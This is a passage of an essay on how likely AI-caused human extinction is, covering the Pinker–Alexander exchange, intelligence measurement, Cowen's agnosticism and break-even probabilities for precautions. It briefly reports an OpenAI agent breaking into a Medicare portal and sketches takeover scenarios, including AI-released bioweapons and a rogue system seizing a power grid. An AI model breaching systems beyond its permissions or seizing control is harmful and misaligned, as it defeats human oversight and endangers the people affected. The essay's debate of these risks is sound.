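People who call AI extinction science fiction would usually reject an estimate of 10%, 0.38% or one in a million. Some mean that the scenario is impossible or makes no sense, some that the idea comes from novels and films, and others that talk of extinction distracts the public from what AI companies are doing now. Only the claim of impossibility implies a probability, which is zero. An idea from a novel may be true or false, and talk of a real danger can still distract people from a more pressing one.

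### Pinker's case against superintelligence

Scott Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. On 20 September 2026 he challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he considers such debates a spectator sport, but stood by his view that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". He began with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that keeps making paperclips until it uses human bodies as raw material. Alexander replied with his own open letter, and Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* on 23 November.

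Pinker starts from the view that intelligence is a collection of skills rather than a single quantity. He adds that any system, however fast it thinks, has to learn about the world through observation and experiment. If he is right, improving language models won't produce a system that can outwit everyone at everything.

According to a Chinese report on the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker also objects that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The usual reply is that a system needs no such desire, because control over people and resources is useful for many other goals. A chess program, for example, takes your queen because that helps it win. But this reply shows only that taking control could be useful to a machine. Whether a particular system would try depends on how people train and restrain it, so the answer is a probability.

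Pinker calls most extinction scenarios preposterous, but he doesn't claim that extinction is impossible. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously enough to want independent oversight, legal liability and human control. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical review of the exchange, Robbins (2026) points out that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it. She also quotes Pinker's description of Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". But "preposterous" could also express a mood, so the strength of Pinker's dismissal depends on his argument about intelligence.

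### Ranking without measuring

Hanania suggested to Pinker in an email exchange that arguments over IQ may have primed people to imagine one scale running through animals, humans and machines. Alexander thinks there is such a scale. He cites studies that find a common factor behind the different mental abilities of rats and of primates, and he also cites the common factor that accounts for most of the variation in AI test scores.

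*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* gives a more careful version of Pinker's complaint. It draws on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it consist of smaller ones, as a long distance consists of shorter distances. He complained that psychologists had built tests that gave intelligence a number without first showing that it had this structure. An IQ score only places a person relative to other people. Someone with an IQ of 140 doesn't have twice the intelligence of someone with 70, because the scale has no zero. The Mohs scale likewise only ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Corundum is about twice as hard as topaz and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum, though each is one step up the scale.

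People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman took this as a sign of a single general ability. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the same pattern would appear even without one, if separate abilities helped one another develop. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined a machine's intelligence mathematically, as its expected performance across every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones. But in 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that how machines rank under this definition depends on which computer you use to judge simplicity, and that with some choices a program that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

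These are good reasons to distrust anyone who predicts the date of superintelligence by extrapolating from past AI models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did something similar when he compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, then projected human-level AI by 2027. But they aren't reasons to think that machines can't become dangerous. Diamond scratches topaz even though its Mohs number is only a rank, and in 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without anyone measuring its intelligence. The danger depends on whether AI systems can outperform people at particular tasks, such as breaking into computers or designing viruses.

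Alexander took his comparison with a cruise ship from a 2017 parody by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, which offers seven arguments that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that size is not a single thing, since a snake can be many feet long but only a few inches high, and a tall, thin person is neither clearly bigger nor clearly smaller than a short, fat one. The parody replaces "intelligence" with "size" in arguments against superintelligence. If the result is absurd, the original argument must either be invalid or rely on something true of intelligence but not of size.

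Pinker does rely on such a limit when he claims that knowledge of the world requires observation and experiment. No comparable limit stops people from building bigger ships. The parody therefore refutes the complaint that intelligence has too many dimensions for "smarter than a human" to mean anything, but not Pinker's claim about knowledge.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Alexander also points to how past predictions about AI turned out. In 2022 the AI critic Gary Marcus noticed that language models failed at simple puzzles, such as how many trophies are on a table after you put down two and add another. Alexander says that he himself predicted larger models would stop making such mistakes, and that Pinker guessed they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved the trophy puzzle. In 2023 Pinker complained that models still couldn't tell that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also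 alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. IT之家 reports that he has since admitted he underestimated them.

The puzzles have become much harder since then. In *AI #189*, an October 2026 issue of his weekly newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. In late November, he reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof was at first 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. If these reports hold up, they disprove the claim that language models will always fall short of human experts at hard intellectual work.

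But mathematicians don't need laboratories, so success in mathematics is weak evidence about the limit Pinker has in mind. Someone designing a virus has to know how it behaves in human bodies, and can't deduce that from axioms. AlphaFold2, the DeepMind system whose predictions of protein structure won a Nobel prize, learned from more than 100,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over decades. An AI system that needed new facts about biology would have to get people to run experiments, or gain control of a laboratory, and then wait for the results. The wait would give people more chances to notice what it was doing. It might not need many new facts, though, since so much of biology is already published.

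AI systems' abilities are also still uneven. The same newsletter that announced the Riemann proof described them as "remarkably bad" at writing. Alexander accepts that AI is better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects it to overtake people even at its weakest skills if it keeps improving. He thinks the improvement will level off eventually, but sees no reason why it should do so just below human ability.

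Language models learn largely from what people have written, and they can most easily surpass it where a computer can check their answers, as in chess and mathematics. In politics or virology, checking an answer may take months and has to happen in the outside world. This could keep AI near human level for longer in the subjects that matter most for a takeover. It supports a later date and a lower probability for a takeover, but not a probability of zero, because AI can still learn from slow feedback.

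### Arguments for strict impossibility

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do claim that no machine can ever equal human intelligence. Their premise in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) is that a computer can only run mathematical models. They argue that human intelligence belongs to a complex system, the brain and nervous system, which constantly changes and interacts with its surroundings. In their view, this system's future behaviour doesn't resemble its past closely enough for anyone to model it with equations or learn it from data.

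This argument doesn't show that matching what the brain achieves requires copying the brain. An aircraft flies without containing a model of a bird. The author Robert Wright made a related point to Yascha Mounk in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*. The researchers who gathered at Dartmouth College in 1956 to found the field of AI assumed that they would have to describe human thought precisely before a machine could reproduce it. Engineers have since built language models without such a description, and Wright thinks these models perform the core functions of a human mind.

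Landgrebe and Smith had anticipated this reply. In a 2019 paper they argued that machine learning could never master human conversation "in its full generality". In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the human. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, people judged it to be the human 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly answer that five minutes of small talk isn't full generality. But as AI improves, there are fewer human abilities they can claim it will never master, and they would have to show that killing everyone requires one of them.

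A reader who finds their proof convincing should not put the probability of extinction at zero either. Someone who is 95% sure the proof is correct, and would otherwise accept Hinton's 10%, should still give at least 0.5%, more than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

In *Should We Be Afraid of AI?*, a 2016 essay in Aeon, the philosopher Luciano Floridi accepted that true AI is logically possible but called it utterly implausible. He objected to how loosely people use the word "could". A person who already feels unwell could be ill tomorrow, and you could be a butterfly dreaming that it is human, but only the first is worth worrying about. Floridi is right that mere logical possibility is no cause for concern. But calling an event utterly implausible means giving it a very low probability, so evidence can count against his claim. His main reason was that nobody knew how to begin building true AI,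 partly because we understand so little about our own brains. If Wright is correct, that ignorance turned out to be much less of an obstacle than Floridi expected.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* comes closer to calling Yudkowsky and Soares's case incoherent. It argues that much of the case makes sense only if machines become conscious and form real intentions, although Yudkowsky and Soares insist that it doesn't matter whether they do. The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar objection more bluntly in 2023, when he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the example of Stockfish, a leading chess program. They write that whether it "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary", and that you will lose to it either way.

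The Hinternet replies that whether an AI wants anything matters for predicting what it will do. That may be true, since a creature with real desires might pursue them in situations its training never covered, where a program without desires would fail. If so, a lack of desires makes harmful behaviour less likely, but it doesn't make the idea of such behaviour incoherent. Researchers can learn how much less likely it is by watching what AI agents do in unfamiliar situations.

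All these objections concern a machine that acts against us by itself. Even a valid proof that no computer can match a human mind would not rule out the scenario that worries Noah Smith, in which an angry teenager wants to do harm and needs the machine only for the virology.

### Ideas that came from novels

History gives some support to critics who say that the fear of AI comes from fiction. The computer scientist Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should eventually expect machines to take control, as they threaten to do in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine could design still better machines if it were cleverer than any human, and remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction.

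Philosophers call judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. H. G. Wells wrote about "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the following year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, shortly after Ernest Rutherford had dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine". Wells also wrote about a time machine, which nobody has built. Both ideas came from the same novelist, so anyone who wanted to know in 1932 which was possible had to study physics.

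In 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technology executives fear a ruthless superintelligence because they are picturing their own companies. Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) that people can find a resemblance like this for anything. Black holes are real, but by the same reasoning, he suggested, physicists must have invented them because star scientists suck up all the money that should go to the humanities.

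The origin of a belief does matter when we have to take someone's word for it. Anyone can examine an argument, so if Hubinger gives one for his 10%, it makes no difference which films he has seen. But if he asks us to trust his judgement, we have good reason to ask what shaped it. A critic who shows that it came mostly from novels removes a reason to believe the 10%, but doesn't give us a reason to believe a lower number.

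In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky himself warned against starting a discussion of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though they were records of past cases. He called this "generalization from fictional evidence". Screenwriters choose events to entertain, so a film isn't a sample of what tends to happen. He thought that films could distort people's judgement even when they know the films are fiction.

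His warning applies equally to comforting stories. People usually beat the robots in films because audiences like to see heroes win, and a film in which everyone died early on would be hard to sell, so these victories are no evidence that we would win. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely because it reminds them of *The Terminator* is making the same mistake as someone who thinks it likely for that reason.

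Some forecasts read like fiction. Pinker opens his November essay with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In mid-2030 an AI releases a dozen biological weapons, waits until they have infected almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less probable. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, half of that chance involves biological weapons, and one in fifty of those cases involves a chemical trigger. The scene then has a probability of 0.1%, a hundredth of the total extinction risk. Pinker can therefore be right that the scene is far-fetched, but to dismiss extinction he would have to show that the other routes are far-fetched too.

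People who warn about AI extinction can hardly avoid being dismissed, because critics call a warning vague if it gives no specific scenario and say it sounds like a film if it does. It would be fairer to ask which steps in the scenario could fail and whether AI could cause extinction without them.

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski did roughly this in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016). He called a computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope", but said that enough people took the idea seriously that we had to take them seriously. He then listed the premises that the philosopher Nick Bostrom needed, beginning with the fact that thinking minds exist, and argued about those. This meant his opponents could answer him point by point, as Soares's institute, MIRI, did in its *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). But MIRI thought the premises concerned him less than the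 possibility that worrying about distant hazards would distract people from the many ways to misuse AI now.

### Distraction and power

Philip Ball's essay in Prospect centres on that concern. He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men who build things the rest of us can't understand. When such men warn that their product might end the world, they add to the myth by making the product sound more impressive. Ball therefore sees less difference than most people do between those who promote AI and those who fear it.

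Ball makes the same complaint about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which companies usually define as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person. When asked whether that includes empathy, proponents of AGI tend to say no. He thinks this leaves a "grab-bag" of abilities that engineers can measure and companies can sell. This is a fair criticism of AGI as an account of the human mind, but it is less relevant to the danger, since an arbitrary list of abilities may still include hacking and virology.

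The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. In Ball's account, they believe industry insiders too readily, whether the insiders are promoting AI or warning about it, and either ignore the critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Stilgoe worries that regulators who plan for a fantasy will "lose sight of where the real power lies". After an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurer, Korman (2026) argued in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that this was a mundane danger and that AI companies were making it worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". According to IT之家, Pinker finds it ironic that many of the people driving the race to release AI products came from the circles that had warned about it.

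Quoting a higher p(doom) doesn't answer these critics, because they haven't given a lower one. To answer Bender, people who worry about extinction would need support from outside the industry. Virologists, security specialists and social scientists with no stake in AI companies could examine the supposed routes to extinction and publish what they find. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon resigned before he went public, which helps a little because neither was promoting an employer's product. But both learned their trade inside the industry, so Bender could reply that they still share its assumptions.

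Researchers have tested part of the claim about distraction. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments in which 10,800 participants saw different news headlines about AI and then answered questions about their worries. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which still worried them more. This is good evidence against the idea that the public can worry about only so much at once. The experiments didn't test whether talk of extinction distracts legislators, who have limited time for drafting bills, or security teams like those Korman has in mind. Testing that would require comparing how parliaments spent their time, or how companies spent their security budgets, before and after extinction became a major topic.

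The dispute over priorities is also partly what *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) called an emerging "identity-based conflict" between people most concerned about AI's present effects and people most concerned about its future risks. The conflict became visible in March 2023, after the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies in an open letter to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, and many who worked on AI policy objected strongly.

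The two groups can still want the same measures. Korman sees an agent that breaks into Medicare as a security failure, and Hubinger could see it as an early warning, but both have reason to demand that OpenAI contain its agents. In the week of the Riemann news, Mowshowitz also listed a new national policy for nucleic acid screening, the checking of orders for synthetic DNA. Ball, who includes help with bioweapons among the risks he accepts as real, has no obvious reason to oppose it. The policy shows that a government can adopt a practical safeguard while the newspapers are full of talk about extinction, though one policy can't show that such talk never displaces other concerns.

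Other measures serve only one side. A limit on the computing power that companies may use to train AI could delay superintelligence but would do little for a novelist whose books they have copied, while a copyright law would help the novelist without delaying superintelligence. If a parliament has time for only one, Ball can't set the probabilities aside as easily as he suggests. If he accepted a 10% chance that everyone will be dead within ten years, he could hardly put copyright first. To rank extinction lower, he has to believe either that it is very unlikely or that the limit wouldn't prevent it.

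## Does refusing to give a number amount to giving a very low one?

Ball never says how likely extinction is, but we can try to infer a number from what he wants governments to do first. Ramsey inferred a traveller's degree of belief from his behaviour at a crossroads, and people who worry about AI can apply the same method to someone who refuses to quantify the risk. If someone says that nobody can estimate the danger and then opposes spending money on it, they seem to be acting on a very low estimate.

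### The break-even probability

A precaution against extinction is worth its cost if it prevents a larger loss, on average, than it costs. To find the average loss it prevents, we multiply the probability of extinction by the share of that risk the precaution removes, and then by the loss if everyone dies. The break-even probability is the one at which the cost and the benefit are equal:

break-even probability = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

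Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and removes a fifth of the extinction risk. If we value 8.2 billion lives at $1 million each, extinction would be a loss of $8,200 trillion, and the measure breaks even at a probability of about 0.006%, or 1 in 16,000. LeCun once gave 0.01% as an upper limit. At that probability, the measure would prevent an expected loss of $164 billion, so even someone with a credence that low should support it. Anyone who opposes it seems to have a credence below 0.006%, even if they refuse to give a number.

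But the result depends heavily on what the measure costs and how well it works.

| Cost of the measure | Share of the risk removed | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | a fifth | 0.006% |
| $100 billion | a thousandth | 1.2% |
| $10 trillion | a fifth | 0.6% |
| $10 trillion | a hundredth | 12% |
| any amount | none | no probability is high enough |

Someone can believe that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction and still oppose a treaty if they think the treaty would cost $10 trillion in lost growth and remove only a hundredth of the risk. We can't infer from their opposition that they assign extinction a low probability unless we know what they expect the treaty to do.

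People can also disagree about how large the loss would be. If we count future generations as well as people now alive, the loss grows and the break-even probability falls. But suppose the $100 billion measure also delays a drug that would have saved a million people. At $1 million per life, the delay adds $1 trillion to the cost and raises the break-even probability to about 0.07%.

The inference also assumes that people should choose whatever has the best expected value, and many refusers don't accept this. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should vote to acquit, because the law requires more certainty than that. Her vote doesn't mean she thinks he is innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs they can't justify. Both could suspect that the risk is well above 0.006% and still oppose the measure.

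If someone has an imprecise credence that runs from 0.001% to 30%, the measure prevents an expected loss of $16 billion at the low end and $492 trillion at the high end. By the formula, they should oppose the measure at the low end and support it at the high end, so they need a further rule to decide. If that rule is to keep the status quo until someone makes a clear case for change, they will oppose the measure even though most of their range lies above the break-even point.

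We can still use the formula to ask someone who refuses to give a number which part of the calculation they reject: the cost, the effect, the loss or the use of expected value. If they accept all four and still oppose the measure, they are committed to a probability below 0.006% and have to defend it like anyone else who gives a tiny number.

### Cowen's radical agnosticism

Two bloggers argued over a refusal of this kind. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, began the exchange with Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). He wrote that almost all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble of American dominance abroad and no truly radical technological change, and that AI was about to end this. He noted that nobody at the beginning of the age of printing foresaw its effects, which in his account included the scientific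 revolution but also the religious wars of the 17th century and the books of Lenin and Hitler. He recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, "where all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely".

Cowen therefore declined to debate the details with people who predict extinction. He thought debating misleads them, because it is much easier to describe how a society would be destroyed than how a new one would hold together, so people become more pessimistic the longer they reason about an unfamiliar future. He called extinction by AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

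His suspicion of long arguments is reasonable, but the 2022 forecasting tournament provides some evidence against it, since months of argument there changed few people's minds.

### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to conclude from having no idea how something will turn out that "Therefore, it'll be fine." He thought people had made the same mistake about when powerful AI would arrive. They assumed it was far away because nobody knew the date, and then GPT-4 appeared.

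Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he constructed three possible ones. He tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers see a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but that would hardly be a reason not to worry.

One version relies on base rates. Things that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, so we should keep our estimate very low until we have strong evidence. Alexander answers that there is no base rate for starships, and that for AI we can choose between several. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since people took up farming, and none killed everyone, which suggests a risk of about 0%. But about a dozen times, a more intelligent species arose from an earlier human-like one and wiped it out, which suggests about 100%. Users of the forum LessWrong call this kind of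 exchange "reference class tennis".

Neither comparison is good. *Australopithecus* didn't design *Homo habilis*, and most inventions, such as the plough, had no conceivable way of killing everyone. But even the more comforting comparison, with past inventions, implies a risk of about 1%. By Laplace's rule of succession, if a hundred inventions haven't caused an extinction, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 102. That is 160 times the break-even probability of the $100 billion measure. The rule probably exaggerates the danger, since ploughs were never a threat, but to take reassurance from that, Cowen would have to argue that AI is more like a plough than a new species.

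Another version estimates the risk by counting possible outcomes, so if we die in one out of a hundred, the chance of dying is 1%. The aliens might instead want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy some uranium or settle on Venus, and adding a hundred more outcomes like these would halve the estimate. Alexander objects that the outcomes on such a list aren't equally likely or equally specific. We could just as easily lengthen the list by dividing up the ways the aliens might kill us, which would make death look more likely.

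Cowen can be right that each specific scenario is a distant possibility even if extinction is not. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, each with a 0.1% chance, and everyone dies in 200 of them. The chance of extinction is then 20%.

In Alexander's remaining version, people assign a probability of zero to anything nobody has proved. He recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. They had found no studies on the subject, so they also had no evidence that it couldn't.

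These replies defeat the inference from "we can't know" to "it will be fine". But Cowen also had an argument about choice, which Alexander didn't discuss. Cowen imagined a critic asking whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answered that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long period of stability is ending with or without AI. If America stopped developing AI, it would still face an unpredictable future, without AI's help against other existential risks and perhaps with China in the lead. If both choices are equally unpredictable, that unpredictability is no reason to prefer either, and we should decide by the benefits we can foresee.

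This argument is not a fallacy, but it depends on the two choices being equally unpredictable, and only one of them involves building something more intelligent than ourselves. There are also options between going ahead and stopping, such as making companies pass safety tests before they release a model. Cowen himself supports alignment research and has funded some through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

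In terms of the break-even formula, Cowen mostly denies that a slowdown would remove much of the risk. If Chinese companies carried on and took less care, a slowdown could even increase the risk, and then no probability of extinction would justify it. He also considers restrictions more harmful than many worriers do. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen 2023) shares an interview summary saying that worriers are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. So we can't infer from his opposition to a slowdown that he assigns extinction a tiny probability.

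Cowen called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility". Alexander asked whether that meant 33%, his own estimate at the time, or 5 to 10%, which a survey suggested was typical of AI researchers, or 1%. He suspected Cowen of choosing the phrase to tell people not to worry while avoiding the arrogance of saying zero. Cowen could reply that he called every future distant, including the good ones. In that case the phrase doesn't imply that extinction is less likely than a good outcome, so it gives no reassurance.

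In a later interview, Cowen said he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world", according to The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. An agnostic could say the same, since someone can be unconvinced by both a claim and its denial. But in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026), he suggested that worriers know deep down that AI "really won't be that bad after all", adding, "Words to live by." This is a forecast, and since he said in 2023 that nobody could predict the effects of AI, he needs to explain how he knows they will be tolerable.

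### Does total ignorance mean 50%?

In his reply to Cowen, Alexander also gave the rule that total ignorance means a probability of 50%. He defended it again in 2024 with the example of whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he had made up.

This rule has the same problem with the starship as it had with AI, nuclear war and pandemics. If we ask whether the aliens will kill everyone, the rule gives 50%. If we ask whether they will kill us, help us or ignore us, it gives a third, and if we list a hundred outcomes, it gives 1%. Alexander rightly complained that dividing the future into a hundred outcomes was arbitrary, but dividing it into two is also arbitrary.

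Alexander's criticism of Cowen doesn't depend on the rule that uncertainty alone implies a 50% probability. He used the rule to argue that anyone with a different estimate must have some reason besides uncertainty. If ignorance by itself doesn't support 50%, it doesn't support a low number either, so Cowen still needs another reason for calling extinction distant. Alexander reached his own estimate of 33% by thinking about AI, so its reliability depends on that reasoning.

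### Why don't worriers bet against the market?

Cowen has also tried to infer beliefs from behaviour, but he does so with people who give high numbers. He asks why they don't bet that share prices will fall if they expect a catastrophe. The writer Tom Chivers objected that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make such a bet a terrible idea, and sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, which would make it pointless.

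Cowen answered that Chivers could keep his shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the option is cheap and pays only in a crash. Cowen thinks that in most extinction scenarios a period of panic would come first, and the owner could collect then. He wrote on Marginal Revolution that people's short positions "reveal your true soul", so he sees it as a sign that worriers don't believe their own warnings when few of them buy these options.

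We can learn little about someone who agrees with Hubinger from whether she buys a put. Suppose a put costs $5,000 a year and pays $250,000 in a crash, so it breaks even if the chance of a crash is 2% a year. A 10% risk of extinction over a decade is about 1% a year. If half of the routes to extinction include a crash during which she can still collect, AI extinction risk adds half a percentage point to her estimate of the yearly chance of a payout. She should buy the put only if she also thinks the chance of an ordinary crash is above 1.5% a year. Her decision depends mostly on her view of ordinary crashes, which she may think AI has made less likely.

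The challenge works better against someone like Yudkowsky. A person who gives doom a 50% chance within four years gives it about 16% a year. On the same assumptions, that adds eight percentage points, which makes the put worth at least $20,000. They could still say that money is of little use in the last months before everyone dies. But if they think the panic might end with humanity surviving, Cowen can fairly ask why they haven't bought any puts.

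Matthew Yglesias (2026), a political columnist, reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have mostly advised him to bet on rising stock prices. They told him to buy shares in Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommend options that pay if the whole market soars. They believe AI will transform the economy and might also kill everyone. The first belief matters more to an investor, so in investment terms the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias finds it "a little embarrassing" for them that their view looks so much like optimism.

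Cowen calls purchases like Nvidia "easy bets", since someone can be totally wrong about AI and still earn a normal return on shares. That is a good reason not to treat buyers' profits as proof that they were right about extinction. It doesn't show that the buyers are insincere, because buying Nvidia makes sense given their view.

A high risk of extinction needn't lower share prices either. A share is worth its future profits, discounted for the delay and for the chance that they never arrive. In the simplest model, companies pay out all their profits, which grow at a yearly rate g. Investors want a yearly return r, and each year there is a chance h that everyone dies. The price of a share is then about

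1 / (r + h − g)

times the coming year's profit. If r is 8%, g is 3% and there is no danger, shares cost 20 times profits. If h rises to 1%, roughly Hubinger's estimate, and AI also raises growth to 4%, they still cost 20 times profits. Shapira has done a calculation of this kind with a doomer's assumptions, and got the same multiple of 20 at which large American companies actually trade.

Shapira concedes more to Cowen on interest rates. People who expect to be either dead or much richer in ten years have little reason to save, so if most investors shared Shapira's views, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings. Ordinary interest rates would therefore be evidence that most investors disagree with him, but they wouldn't show that he is inconsistent, as Cowen claims the worriers are.

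According to Strange Loop Canon's *betting on ai risk*, another common reply is that an AI catastrophe is an unknown unknown, which markets will never price sensibly. Cowen answers that if markets misprice long-term risks, people worried about AI have even more reason to buy puts. He is right if the mispricing makes the puts too cheap.

Bryan Caplan judges whether doomers are sincere by whether they borrow. In 2017 he paid Yudkowsky $100 for a bet on the end of the world. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announces a bet on the same terms with a second opponent, Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will repay $500 plus inflation if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan thinks a sincere doomer would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their final years, and he says he has never met a doomer who claimed to be doing so.

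Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance over the next decade still has a 90% chance of having to repay a ten-year loan. The risk lowers the effective interest rate from 7% to about 6%, and few people would borrow heavily to save one percentage point. Caplan's test can therefore count against people who are nearly certain that the end will come soon, but it doesn't count against Hubinger.

### Refusers who are worried

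Insurers, who stake money on their estimates, are trying to avoid covering some AI risks, rather than covering them cheaply as we would expect if they assumed the risks were low. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* reports that insurers find the threats from AI too new and poorly understood to price. Insurance Services Office, which writes standard contracts for the industry, has released a template that excludes damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims, and several big insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude such threats. These exclusions concern ordinary damage rather than extinction, which would leave no insurer to pay claims. But they show that someone who can't estimate a risk may decide to avoid it instead of treating it as small.

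Geoffrey Hinton draws the same conclusion about AI. He said on *Newsnight* that nobody can estimate the risk and that "we should obviously be cautious", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). His reason for both was that we have never before created beings that may soon be smarter than us. Without precedents, any estimate is unreliable and nobody has practised dealing with the danger. He told the Guardian in October that if AI takes over, we won't get a second chance, according to a Chinese account of the interview on 凤凰网. A person can act on that reason without deciding whether the risk is 5% or 20%.

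In an interview summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, but said that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". His support for the $100 billion measure doesn't depend on their accuracy. Even the 1% that he calls foolishly low is more than 160 times the break-even probability, so his estimate could be a hundred times too high and he would still have reason to support the measure.

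Paul Christiano gave an estimate of 10 to 20% in 2023. When he took on a safety role at OpenAI in September 2026, he instead warned, without giving a number, of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, so he was expressing more alarm in this warning than in his earlier estimate.

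Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind would say only that the risk of extinction is not zero. Her chief executive, Demis Hassabis, supports Dario Amodei's call to slow the development of the most advanced AI, according to Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S*. Given his support for a slowdown, it would be odd to take her not giving a percentage as a sign that the company's leaders dismiss the danger.

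Supporting a slowdown doesn't show that an executive thinks extinction is likely, either. Michael Burry, the investor known for predicting the American housing crash, calls the AI companies' warnings "self-serving". He argues that a slowdown would protect the leading American firms from Chinese and open-source competitors, and that a product powerful enough to end the world sounds like a good investment. Burry is guessing at motives, and Anthropic was warning about catastrophe years before this dispute. Still, an executive who puts the risk of extinction at 0.001% could support a slowdown for the reasons he gives.

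Gary Marcus is worried about AI but doesn't share the insiders' forecasts. He wrote that Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but called his account "disconcerting (and plausible)" in a passage that Talking Points Memo quotes. He found Coxon's picture of dangerous thinking inside OpenAI and Anthropic plausible, which doesn't mean he agrees that everyone may be dead by 2030. In another post the same day, he was more dismissive of extinction and drew attention to smaller catastrophes.

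The article in Talking Points Memo takes up that suggestion with the example of a rogue AI system that seizes the power grid of the Pacific Northwest and keeps the engineers out. We can picture this event, ask how it might happen and consider whether companies are building systems faster than they can learn to control them. The author thinks extinction is a poor way to approach such questions, partly because every other danger looks trivial beside it. Someone who takes this advice stops arguing about p(doom) but may still demand much the same controls on AI companies as Hubinger would.

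A worried person who gives a number and one who refuses may differ little in practice. Axios notes that inside an AI company, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Hinton gives his numbers only to show that the risk is serious. Harford describes a prediction that had nothing to do with foresight. After the court astrologer of Louis XI of France correctly predicted a lady's death, the king decided to have him killed, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer survived by saying that he would die three days before the king.

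Hinton gives his number more honestly than the astrologer does, since he says what it is for. But if he uses 10% to mean "we don't know, and it could be very bad", he agrees with Harford, who doubts that anyone can produce a sensible estimate and still wants a serious discussion of how to stop AI from killing everyone.

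## Why do critics and defenders of high estimates treat the three as one?

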